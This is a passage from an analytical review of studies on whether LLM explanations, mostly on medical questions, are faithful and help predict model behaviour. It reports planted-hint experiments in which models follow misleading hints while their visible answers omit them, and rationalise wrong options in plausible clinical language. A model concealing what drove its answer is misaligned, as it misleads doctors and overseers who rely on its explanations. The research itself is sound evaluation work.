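Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed each concept from the question in turn. The causal faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer:

$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{number of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer}}{\text{number of cited concepts}}$$

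They report that only 23.3% of cited concepts were necessary, although two of their tables imply an average of 25%. The score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). They call this the correctness paradox and suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts, then justify them with plausible clinical language.

Bolla and colleagues do not report how often answers changed when nothing was removed, but another part of their study allows a good estimate. They asked each question ten times and measured how often a model gave the same answer. If a model gives its most common answer in 73% of runs, a new run will differ from an earlier one at least 27% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for all six models.

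| Model | Runs with the same answer | Changes to expect with nothing removed | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 92% | at least 8% | 33% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | at least 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM | 73% | at least 27% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | at least 8% | 25% |
| MedGemma | 96% | at least 4% | 23% |
| MiniMax | 91% | at least 9% | 13% |

The comparison assumes that the removal test used the same sampling settings as the repeated runs. If it did, random variation could account for all of OpenBioLLM's score and most of MiniMax's. DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma score well above the level random variation could produce, so removing concepts probably affected their decisions.

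Random variation may also explain much of the correctness paradox. Models tend to get a question wrong when they are unsure of it, and an unsure model changes its answer more easily, whatever the researchers remove. Bolla and colleagues found that the more consistently a model answered a question, the lower its score (a rank correlation of −0.466). A score that counts changed answers will be lower for stable answers even if the explanations are equally faithful. The correlation could also reflect what Bolla and colleagues warn of, that a consistent model may have a stable shortcut. A fairer comparison would match correct and incorrect answers by consistency.

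In the paper's worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o mini chose low parathyroid hormone, a sign of DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts, including "DiGeorge Syndrome" and "Hypoparathyroidism". Neither term appears in the case as printed, and the paper does not explain how they could be removed. Yet it counts both among the three concepts whose removal changed the answer. If the researchers removed nothing, the change was random. If they removed the option about parathyroid hormone, the answer had to change. Without these two concepts, the question would score one in three instead of three in five.

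Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Much of this difference may lie in how the models labelled concepts rather than in how they reasoned, because a single model's lists from repeated runs on the same question overlapped by only 3% to 13%.

### When one clue can stand in for another

Even with perfect controls, removing one piece of evidence at a time can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. Doctors diagnose acute pancreatitis if a patient has any two of three findings: typical abdominal pain, a blood lipase level at least three times the upper limit of normal, and characteristic changes on a scan. Suppose a patient has all three, and a model applies the rule correctly and cites all three. Removing any one finding leaves two, so the diagnosis doesn't change and the explanation scores zero, even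 though it accurately describes what the model did.

The table compares this model with three others that write the same explanation but decide differently.

| How the model decides | Is the explanation faithful? | Single removals that change the answer | Removals of two findings that change it | Does removing all three change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two findings are enough | yes | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | yes |
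| It needs all three findings | yes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | yes |
| It looks only at the scan | no | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | yes |
| It looks only at the patient's age | no | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | no |

When findings are removed one at a time, the model that follows the medical rule scores the same as the model that uses only age, and lower than the model that uses the scan but ignores the other two findings. Removing all the cited evidence together, as the comprehensiveness measure does, exposes the age-only model. Removing pairs also exposes the scan-only model. The drawback is the amount of computation, since five cited concepts have 31 possible combinations to remove, and each needs several runs.

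This problem probably affected all three medical studies. In the newborn's case, removing the small jaw and cleft palate did not change the model's answer, and the researchers classed these features as an after-the-fact rationalisation. But the heart defect remained, and it may have been enough on its own to produce the same answer. In the cheerleader's case, removing the word "anorexic" had almost no effect on any model. Matton and colleagues suspect that the models could still infer the eating disorder from her refusal of food and her insistence that she was fat. They plan to edit related concepts together. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the evidence, and Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues may remain.

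Replacing a fact can work better than removing it. If the question states that the patient has a healthy attitude to food, the model has less reason to infer anorexia from the other clues. But replacement does not help with a rule like the one for pancreatitis, because two abnormal findings are still enough for the diagnosis if the third is normal.

Removing evidence from a question can also make that evidence look more important than it is. When GPT-4o edited one MedQA question for Matton and colleagues, it removed the mention of a mass on the ultrasound scan but still asked which cells "this adnexal mass" came from. A model might change its answer simply because the question no longer makes sense.

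So the low scores are weak evidence of unfaithfulness. They show that a reader can't assume each cited finding was necessary for the answer, but not that three quarters of the findings had no influence on it.

### Planting a hint

Hint tests avoid the problem of redundant evidence because the researcher adds a hint to the question and changes nothing else. If the model switches to the hinted answer much more often than chance would explain, the hint influenced its answers. The researcher then checks whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

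In their second experiment, Afolabi and colleagues gave the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B. When the correct answer to the real question was a different option, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but the models rarely followed it, so the explanations left out little. Gemini may be an exception. It answered 80% of the questions correctly when B was right and 97% when B was wrong, so the examples may have made it avoid B. If so, its explanations did omit an influence. The paper treats positional bias as minimal for all three models and does not explore this possibility.

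The third experiment added an explicit hint, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B." When the hint was wrong, Claude chose the hinted option in 80% of cases, ChatGPT-5 in 74% and Gemini in 85%. Accuracy fell from about 90% to between 13% and 26%, a drop far too large to be random. Claude acknowledged the hint in its explanation in 51 of the 100 cases. A search for phrases such as "based on the hint" found no acknowledgements from ChatGPT-5 or Gemini, though it could have missed subtler ones. Claude followed the wrong hint 80% of the time whether or not it acknowledged the hint.

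These results are much stronger evidence than the redaction results that the explanations were incomplete. A reader would have seen a medical argument for the wrong option and no sign of what had prompted it. However, the hint was blunt, and a model may have treated it as an instruction to justify B. The prompt also allowed only two to four sentences of reasoning, and the user who wrote the hint would already know about it.

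Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested subtler hints in *MedOmni-45°*. They took 1,804 medical questions, most based on Chinese textbooks and licensing examinations, and wrote seven kinds of hint for each. Some cited a clinical guideline or a user's opinion. Others highlighted an option, hid the answer in structured data or referred to the model's own earlier response. Each kind came in two versions that favoured different options. Seven models gave about 189,000 responses in total, and a language model judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

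QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, had the highest faithfulness score, up to 84%. GPT-4o scored only 20% to 30%, although it was the most accurate model without hints and one of the two most resistant to them. Average scores were below 10% for hints in structured data and hints about an earlier response.

The paper's formula does not fit all of these figures. It gives the share of all cases in which a model switched to the hinted option and acknowledged the hint. A score of 84% would therefore mean that QwQ-32B switched in at least 84% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with its above-average resistance to hints. Ji and colleagues probably divided by the number of switches instead. The choice of denominator matters most for hints about an earlier response, which rarely changed the answer. Under the printed formula, the low score for these hints could simply reflect how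 rarely models switched.

### What the response leaves out

Afolabi and colleagues could read only the models' final responses. Many current models first write a long chain of thought that the provider may keep hidden, and a hint may appear there but not in the response. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared the chain of thought with the response. They added to medical questions either a false clinical claim supporting a wrong option or a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. Such errors can occur in practice, for example when staff copy a mistaken diagnosis from note to note until it looks like established history.

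The first two columns of results cover 8,627 questions, and the last two cover a subset of 1,153.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after a false claim | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response mentions the false claim | Response mentions the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

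The bare assertion was more persuasive than the false evidence, but responses mentioned the assertion much less often. When a response did not mention it, the model had chosen the wrong option 61% to 88% of the time. The source of the hint also mattered, as GPT-5.4 largely ignored assertions attributed to the patient.

The chain of thought mentioned the misleading text much more often, in 81% to 98% of cases for the two models where it is visible. *Lie to Me* (2026), a general study of reasoning models, found a similar gap, in which about 87.5% of reasoning texts acknowledged the hints but only 28.6% of answers did. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini may therefore have discussed the hints in reasoning that Afolabi and colleagues could not see. This would not make their explanations any more complete for a doctor who sees only the response.

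### Can an explanation be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits a hint the model used may be incomplete but accurate in everything it does include, because any short account in words must leave out parts of the model's computation. They also warn that training models to mention hints may not make their explanations more faithful in general.

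One study tested three small models on general reasoning questions with three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares beside the favoured option. By the usual hint test, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful in every setting. The study then applied other tests to the same chains. Replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. Another test made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps, which changed one model's answer in at least half of the cases where the test could be applied.

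A language model judged whether each chain mentioned the hint, but it found only 31% of the mentions, and only 36% of those it reported were real. The researchers therefore repeated the two tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

They also sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 0.9 for one model with 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the model used the hint in its reasoning but often left it out of its explanations. But the chance will rise with $k$ for any model that occasionally mentions the hint. If a model does so at random in 13% of responses, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or about 0.89. The chance barely rose for the black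 squares and metadata, perhaps only because mentions of them were extremely rare. A patient or doctor also normally reads only one response.

Their best argument comes from mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let $x$ be the original question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains of thought that the model wrote for each, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. Then

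$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added to the question but the model's original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the original question is kept but the reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote after seeing the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, all three small models showed an indirect effect, so the hint had changed their answers by changing their reasoning, even though that reasoning did not mention the professor.

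Linzmayer and Elhadad found the same pattern in medicine. They took 40 chains of thought in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B had accepted a wrong answer without mentioning the misleading text. They cut each chain at various points, attached the first part to the question without the misleading text, and let the model continue. The wrong answer typically became the more likely outcome about a third of the way through the chain when the misleading text was a false clinical claim, and about 70% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. However, a model may also settle on its answer late when it has not been misled.

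Both studies therefore give good reason to reject the claim that reasoning which omits a hint must have been made up afterwards and played no part in the decision. But a doctor who asks why a model recommended a drug may want to know both whether the stated argument affected the recommendation and what led the model to that argument. If an old note wrongly recommends the drug, the model may build a pharmacological case for it and then rely on that case. An explanation that gives the pharmacology but omits the note answers only the first question, and the doctor would have no reason to check the note.

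## Whether the explanation helps predict the model's behaviour

A doctor who regularly uses a model needs some idea of what it will recommend for the next patient. Simulatability is how well an observer (a person or another model) predicts a model's answers with the help of its explanation. Researchers score the predictions against the model's actual answers, so they don't need a reference explanation or an expert's opinion of the reasoning.

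### Early measures and label leakage

Early studies asked the observer to predict the same answer that the explanation accompanied. The trouble is label leakage, in which an explanation gives the answer away by restating it. Here are three explanations of the antiemetic answer:

| Explanation | Gives away the answer? | Gives a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Metoclopramide is the drug she must not have | yes | no |
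| Metoclopramide raises prolactin, which may stimulate some breast tumours | yes | yes |
| A drug that raises prolactin may stimulate some breast tumours | only to readers who know which drug does this | yes |

An observer who reads the top explanation will name the right drug every time and learn nothing about why the model chose it.

The simplest measure ignores this problem. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2021), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, calculated how much an explanation improves a trained observer's accuracy. With $x$ for the input, $z$ for the explanation and $\hat{y}$ for the answer,

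$$\text{rationale quality} = \text{acc}(x, z \to \hat{y}) - \text{acc}(x \to \hat{y})$$

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to control for leakage. Their observer, a small language model called T5, predicted each answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it succeeded with the explanation alone, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated the average gain $G$ separately for the leaking and non-leaking groups, and gave both groups equal weight:

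$$G_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, z_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}})$$

Here $n_k$ is the size of group $k$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the observer predicts the answer correctly from the information after the bar and 0 if not. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 60% to 100%, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The plain gain is 0.35, but LAS is (0.40 − 0.10)/2 = 0.15.

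Hase and colleagues did not regard leakage as a fault in itself. They estimated that human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. This makes LAS fragile, because half of the e-SNLI score for human explanations depends on the roughly 3% that don't leak the answer. LAS also puts the top two explanations in the table into the same group, although only one gives a reason.

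*REV* (2022) deals with that case by comparing the explanation with $b$, a bare sentence that combines the question and the answer:

$$\text{REV} = \log p(\hat{y} \mid z, b) - \log p(\hat{y} \mid b)$$

An explanation that adds nothing to the bare sentence scores about zero. *RORA* (2024) uses a small model to find the words that give away the answer, then trains the observer not to rely on them.

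*FRAME* (2022) proposed that such measures should give their highest scores to reference explanations, respond sensibly when someone alters an explanation's meaning, and not depend on how good the model is at the task. It tested existing measures on three datasets, and none met all three conditions.

These measures are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers had to train observers for each dataset, and current models usually restate the answer in their explanations. A simpler test is to ask the observer to predict the model's answer to a different question, since the explanation cannot simply repeat that answer.

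### Predicting answers to changed questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. In one of their examples, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because a BLT contains bacon and most people in Morocco do not eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was factually correct but misleading about how GPT-4 would answer the related question.

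Their method starts with a language model, which reads the explanation and writes related questions. People then decide what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each one. Let $C^*$ be the set of questions for which it implies an answer, $h(x')$ the implied answer to question $x'$, and $\hat{y}(x')$ the model's actual answer. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbb{1}[h(x') = \hat{y}(x')], \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity of pairs in } C^*$$

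If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5/6. The other four questions do not count. An explanation that implies very few answers can therefore still have high precision, which is why the researchers also measured generality. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to a wider range of questions.

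Annotators disagreed about what an explanation implies. For example, it may be unclear whether a model's comparison of monkey and human lifespans shows how it will compare those of turtles and sharks. To reduce such disagreement, Chen and colleagues told annotators to judge what the explanation logically implied, and to use their own general knowledge only for what it didn't cover. Even so, agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.50 on yes-or-no questions that need several facts, and 0.27 on a task of choosing the better of two replies.

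Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% when the models chose between two answers. Chains of thought were not substantially better than post-hoc explanations. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make it more predictable.

As a check, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect a thoroughly wrong explanation. But a precision of 80% does not show how much a normal explanation helps, because an observer might have done nearly as well by assuming the model would give the same answer again, or the correct one. To measure the benefit, the researchers would also have needed predictions made without the explanation.

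### A test on 18 models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that comparison. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets are medical, with questions about whether a patient has heart disease, whether a patient has diabetes, and whether breast cancer came back. The others cover incomes, bank marketing, employees leaving their jobs, and dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups.

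A typical heart disease question describes a man between 40 and 50 with normal cholesterol and blood pressure and chest pain that is not typical of angina, and gives a few test results. The model answers yes or no and explains why. The second question in the pair describes another patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two of these details.

Using real records avoids creating patients who could not exist. When the researchers applied the editing method of Matton and colleagues to the breast cancer data, changing one detail at a time, it produced a record of a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

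Five language models acted as observers. Each saw the original question, the model's answer and the second question, and predicted the model's next answer with and without the explanation. The main measure is the normalised simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 70% to 79%. The gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30. This is a net figure, so the explanations may have corrected 14 predictions in every 100 and made 5 correct ones wrong.

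All 18 models had a positive gain, from 0.11 to 0.37. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Observers' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.36 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
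| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 | 7.8% |

Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend, so newer and stronger models will not necessarily give better explanations of their decisions.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers predict the model's behaviour wrongly after reading it. The share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% to 15.1% across the models for which they report it. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

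However, the label is a little too strong in general, because the definition doesn't require that the observers would have predicted correctly without the explanation. For some of these pairs, all five observers would probably have been wrong without it too, so the explanation failed to help them but did not mislead them.

In the breast cancer data, pairs that differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy were 1.83 times as likely as other pairs to fool all the observers. The degree of malignancy, which influenced the models' answers most, had no such effect. A doctor could not assume that explanations are either most or least reliable about the most important findings.

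NSG also varied by subject, averaging 0.43 for diabetes but only 0.06 for the car dilemmas, where several small models had negative gains. Random variation in the models' answers explains some, but not most, of the shortfall from 1. Even an observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to every question would have reached only 0.78, compared with the measured 0.36.

### What the gain consists of

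An explanation might help an observer just by adding relevant information, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that gave the same answer but came from a different family. They limited this test to the top three models in each of five families.

The average NSG per family ranged from 0.30 to 0.36 with the models' own explanations and from 0.28 to 0.33 with other models' explanations. The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

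In one example from the employee data, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would leave soon. The main reason in GPT-5.2's explanation was that she had only just joined the company, while the main reason in Claude's was her low pay given her age and education. The second question was about a woman with more education and a longer time in the job. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted the model's answer correctly when they had its own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

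But such cases account for little of the gain, since between 88% and 95% of it remained when another model wrote the explanation. Models trained on similar text may well use similar criteria, so another model's explanation can fairly describe what this one does. Alternatively, most of the gain could have little to do with how this particular model decided.

Some of the benefit of the explanations comes from reducing the observers' tendency to predict changes that don't happen. When a model had given the same answer to both questions, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% of the time with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger observer, the rate fell from 17% to 12%. Telling the observers how often models change their answers on such pairs might have removed some of these errors without any explanation, and would be a useful control.

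Mayne and colleagues treat the advantage of a model's own explanations as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, but another interpretation assumes less. A model that associates short employment with leaving will tend to mention short employment when explaining one answer and rely on it when answering the next question. Its explanation will then help an observer predict its next answer, even if the model has no access to what produced the first. The explanation would correctly describe a tendency of the model but might not be faithful to the particular decision.

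A faithful explanation can also fail to help predict a model's behaviour. In another car dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it had chosen arbitrarily between two equivalent outcomes. If that was true, no observer could have used the explanation to predict the model's next choice, so it would have received no credit on the test despite being faithful.

### People gain less than models

All the observers in that study were models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 volunteers, from bachelor's to PhD students. The volunteers read general-knowledge questions with GPT-4's answers and predicted its answers to changed versions of the questions, first without its explanation and then with it. They had to choose yes or no each time, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

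Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of only about 0.05, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. With 700 predictions in each phase, such a small increase in accuracy could be chance. The increase in confidence is large, though some of it may come from seeing the material a second time. This combination is still worrying for anyone who plans to give explanations to doctors or lawyers, because people who feel they understand a model have less reason to check it.

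The participants' notes help explain the result. Participants did well when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question, but struggled when the question altered a condition the explanation had not addressed. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from it that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

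They also compared seven ways of changing the questions. The next table gives the accuracy of the volunteers and of GPT-4.1 as an observer. GPT-4.1 could decline to guess, which counted as an error. Its figures in the table cover only GPT-4's chains of thought.

| Change to the question | Example | People, without and with explanation | GPT-4.1, without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82%, 84% | 33%, 56% |
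| Different word | "a car" becomes "a sports car" | 76%, 80% | 35%, 50% |
| Added facts | the possible pet is a large wild tiger | 76%, 82% | 82%, 83% |
| Reversed assumption | the sea is 4,000 metres higher | 36%, 40% | 53%, 72% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | varies | 58%, 58% | 60%, 78% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | varies | 56%, 54% | 49%, 69% |
| Written by GPT-4 | varies | 46%, 47% | 66%, 81% |

The explanations barely helped GPT-4.1 on questions with added facts, but they produced a gain of 23 points on questions with changed quantities. People, however, gained most on questions with added facts. Hong and Roth conclude that the choice of changed questions is part of the evaluation because it affects the result.

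GPT-4.1's gains also look larger than they are, because explanations made it guess more often. On the questions written by GPT-4, it guessed 77% of the time without the explanation and 92% of the time with it. Its guesses were right 86% of the time without the explanation and 88% with it. If a coin toss had settled the questions it left unanswered, its accuracy would have risen from about 78% to 85%, a gain of about 7 points instead of the reported 15.

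Models were poor substitutes for people in this task. The volunteers' yes-or-no predictions matched those of a model observer only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but their annotators had strict rules for judging what an explanation implied, which ordinary users do not have. Mayne and colleagues' results therefore show that explanations contain information a model can use, but do not show that people will use it.

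### Training a model to be more predictable

If an observer can score explanations automatically, a developer can train on that score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this in five steps:

1. They paired each question with a changed version. In one set of experiments, the original contained a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed version did not. In another, a language model wrote a related question.
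2. The model answered both, with a chain of thought.
3. An observer model read the chain of thought for the original question and predicted the answer to the changed one.
4. If it predicted wrongly, the model rewrote its chain of thought, up to ten times, until the observer got the answer right.
5. Training made the successful chains of thought more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely.

To penalise false alarms as well as missed cases for hints, the researchers used the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the observer recognised and the share of uninfluenced answers that it did not flag. On the sentence-pair task that e-SNLI extends, training raised the share of influenced answers recognised from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. If the false-alarm rate were 3% both before and after training, the score would have risen from about 0.34 to 0.92.

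The score rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. The training rewards a model for reporting an influence, not for resisting it, so one trained model still changed its moral verdict to agree with a user but wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

The benefit carried over to medical questions with hints. A smaller model trained on general exam questions improved from 0.25 to 0.72 on MedQA. But the benefit did not carry over well to hints *against* an option. Training a model on these raised its score only from 53% to 57%.

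Observer accuracy rose much less on related questions without hints, by about 2 points. On law exam questions and one set of moral questions, observers who saw only the model's answers also improved, so the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test knowledge, observers did not improve.

Hase and Potts offer a plausible reason for the difference. In a further experiment, they moved the hint to the changed question, so the model had to describe in advance how a hint would affect it and could only guess which of several hints to discuss. Similarly, a model explaining a drug choice might change its recommendation if the patient had kidney disease, were pregnant or took a certain medicine, and a short explanation can't cover every possibility. Training can teach a model to report a known kind of influence when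 it is present in the question being answered. This is valuable, but much narrower than making the model's behaviour predictable in general.

### Medical advice in free text

The studies described so far used questions with a fixed set of answers. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested longer outputs, including advice on health questions from a Taiwanese website. An observer can't predict the exact wording of such advice, so the researchers checked whether particular points reappeared.

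Suppose GPT-4 Turbo suggests an allergy test and a nasal spray, explaining that the patient has had a runny nose and frequent sneezing for over three months. A language model then writes a question from another patient. If every detail in the explanation also applies to this patient, the reader should expect the same suggestions. Precision is the share of these expected suggestions that appear in GPT-4 Turbo's advice to the second patient.

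| Task | Chain of thought | Post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In an automatic evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3, precision for medical advice was similar, from 0.46 to 0.66.

Limpijankit and colleagues concluded that explanations are less reliable for tasks that depend on knowledge than for those that depend on a skill, such as summarising. Precision was 1.00 when the model had to follow its original explanation, and they attributed the low scores to the model's failure to do so.

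That check is not conclusive, because good advice should change when a new patient adds something important. The researchers give the example of a person who has chest pain during exercise. If the person also mentions a new supplement with a lot of caffeine, the right advice may be to stop taking it. Because all the symptoms in the original explanation are still present, the method would treat the original suggestions as correct and lower the model's score for giving better ones. A fair test would need a doctor to decide whether the added facts justify different advice.

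The medical part of the study also had practical problems. The language model split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news. In one case, it listed a possible cause, asthma brought on by heat, as a symptom. Only 52 of the 90 changed medical questions included all the intended details. The annotators were students in a language technology laboratory who were not required to have medical knowledge, and the study did not measure how well they could predict the advice without the explanation. The low scores are a reason for caution about medical explanations, but they are weak evidence of how unpredictable the models were.

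### What carries over to expert work

Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence that explanations help observers predict a model's behaviour, and three of their datasets are medical. However, these datasets describe each patient in a short list of 8 to 13 details and ask a yes-or-no question. An explanation only has to cover which details matter and in which direction, and an observer only has to apply it to a patient who differs in one or two details. A real case may include pages of notes, several possible treatments, and facts that matter only in combination.

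The gain seems to shrink as the task moves away from this format. For Qwen 3 32B, it fell steadily as the researchers allowed more details to differ. When they used written questions about social stereotypes instead of profiles, NSG was 0.09 for Qwen 3 32B and 0.03 for Gemma 3 27B. The format may not be the only cause, because the subject changed too, and gains were also low for the car dilemmas.

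The models were also not very accurate on the medical tasks. On the heart disease task, which had two possible answers, their accuracy was between 48% and 61%. Their explanations helped observers predict these answers, many of which were wrong. This can be useful, because a doctor who can foresee a model's mistakes can avoid them. But NSG doesn't measure whether the model's criteria are medically sound, so a high score can't replace expert ratings or a check of expert alignment.

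A specialist's judgement would matter most in choosing the changed questions. For example, GPT-4 stated that metoclopramide is unsuitable because the patient is 65. The table shows the answers a reader would expect from that explanation, and the answers two hypothetical models would give, one relying on the patient's age and the other on the breast cancer.

| New patient | Expected from the explanation | Model that relies on age | Model that relies on breast cancer |
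|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 70 with breast cancer | rules it out | rules it out | rules it out |
| Woman of 40 with breast cancer | allows it | allows it | rules it out |
| Man of 70 with lung cancer | rules it out | rules it out | allows it |

If only the woman of 70 were tested, the explanation would look equally good for both models. The other two patients reveal a difference between the models, and a pharmacist would immediately think of testing those patients. Someone without the relevant knowledge might change the woman's weight or home town instead and learn very little.

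None of these studies used doctors or lawyers as observers. Specialists may gain less from explanations than the model observers did, because they can often predict a good model's answer by working out the right one. If a pharmacist already predicts 95% of a model's answers correctly, 200 predictions leave only 10 errors to correct. If explanations corrected three of them, the NSG would be 0.30, as in the earlier example, but the estimate would be very uncertain. Hase and Potts faced a similar problem and kept only the changed questions on which the model and the observer disagreed about the right answer. An evaluation with pharmacists could do the same, using cases in which the model departs from standard practice, since that is when a pharmacist most needs to know what the model will do.

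## Whether a written explanation counts as useful interpretability

Researchers can agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether free-text explanations make a model interpretable, because they want different things from an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how other researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside parts that did ordinary addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.

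Whether that is a good explanation depends on the reader's purpose:

| What the reader wants | Does the schoolbook explanation provide it? |
|---|---|
| An account of the computation | No, because it leaves out the lookup table |
| A guide to future behaviour | Mostly. The model will probably add 48 and 27 correctly too, but a reader could not foresee an error that comes from the lookup table |
| A justification that someone can check | Yes. Six and nine make 15, and the carried one makes the tens nine, so the sum is 95 whatever produced it |

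A justification may be enough for a pharmacist deciding whether to follow a model's recommendation, but an engineer who wants to repair the model needs an account of how it computed that recommendation.

Atakishiyev and colleagues note that the field has traditionally defined interpretability as how far a person can understand a model's inner workings without further processing, as with a small decision tree. By that definition, no free-text explanation can make a large language model interpretable. They also list five purposes for explaining AI systems: complying with rules, advancing science, satisfying customers, finding faults and informing society. An explanation used to find faults has to be close to the model's computation, but a customer may only want a reason that makes sense.

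Many researchers treat written reasoning as interpretability. Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought did so, including 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 on autonomous driving. Their figure of 25% for law is based on only four papers.

### The argument for written explanations

The case for counting them as useful interpretability has three premises:

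1. They carry information about the model that wrote them.
2. A specialist can check them.
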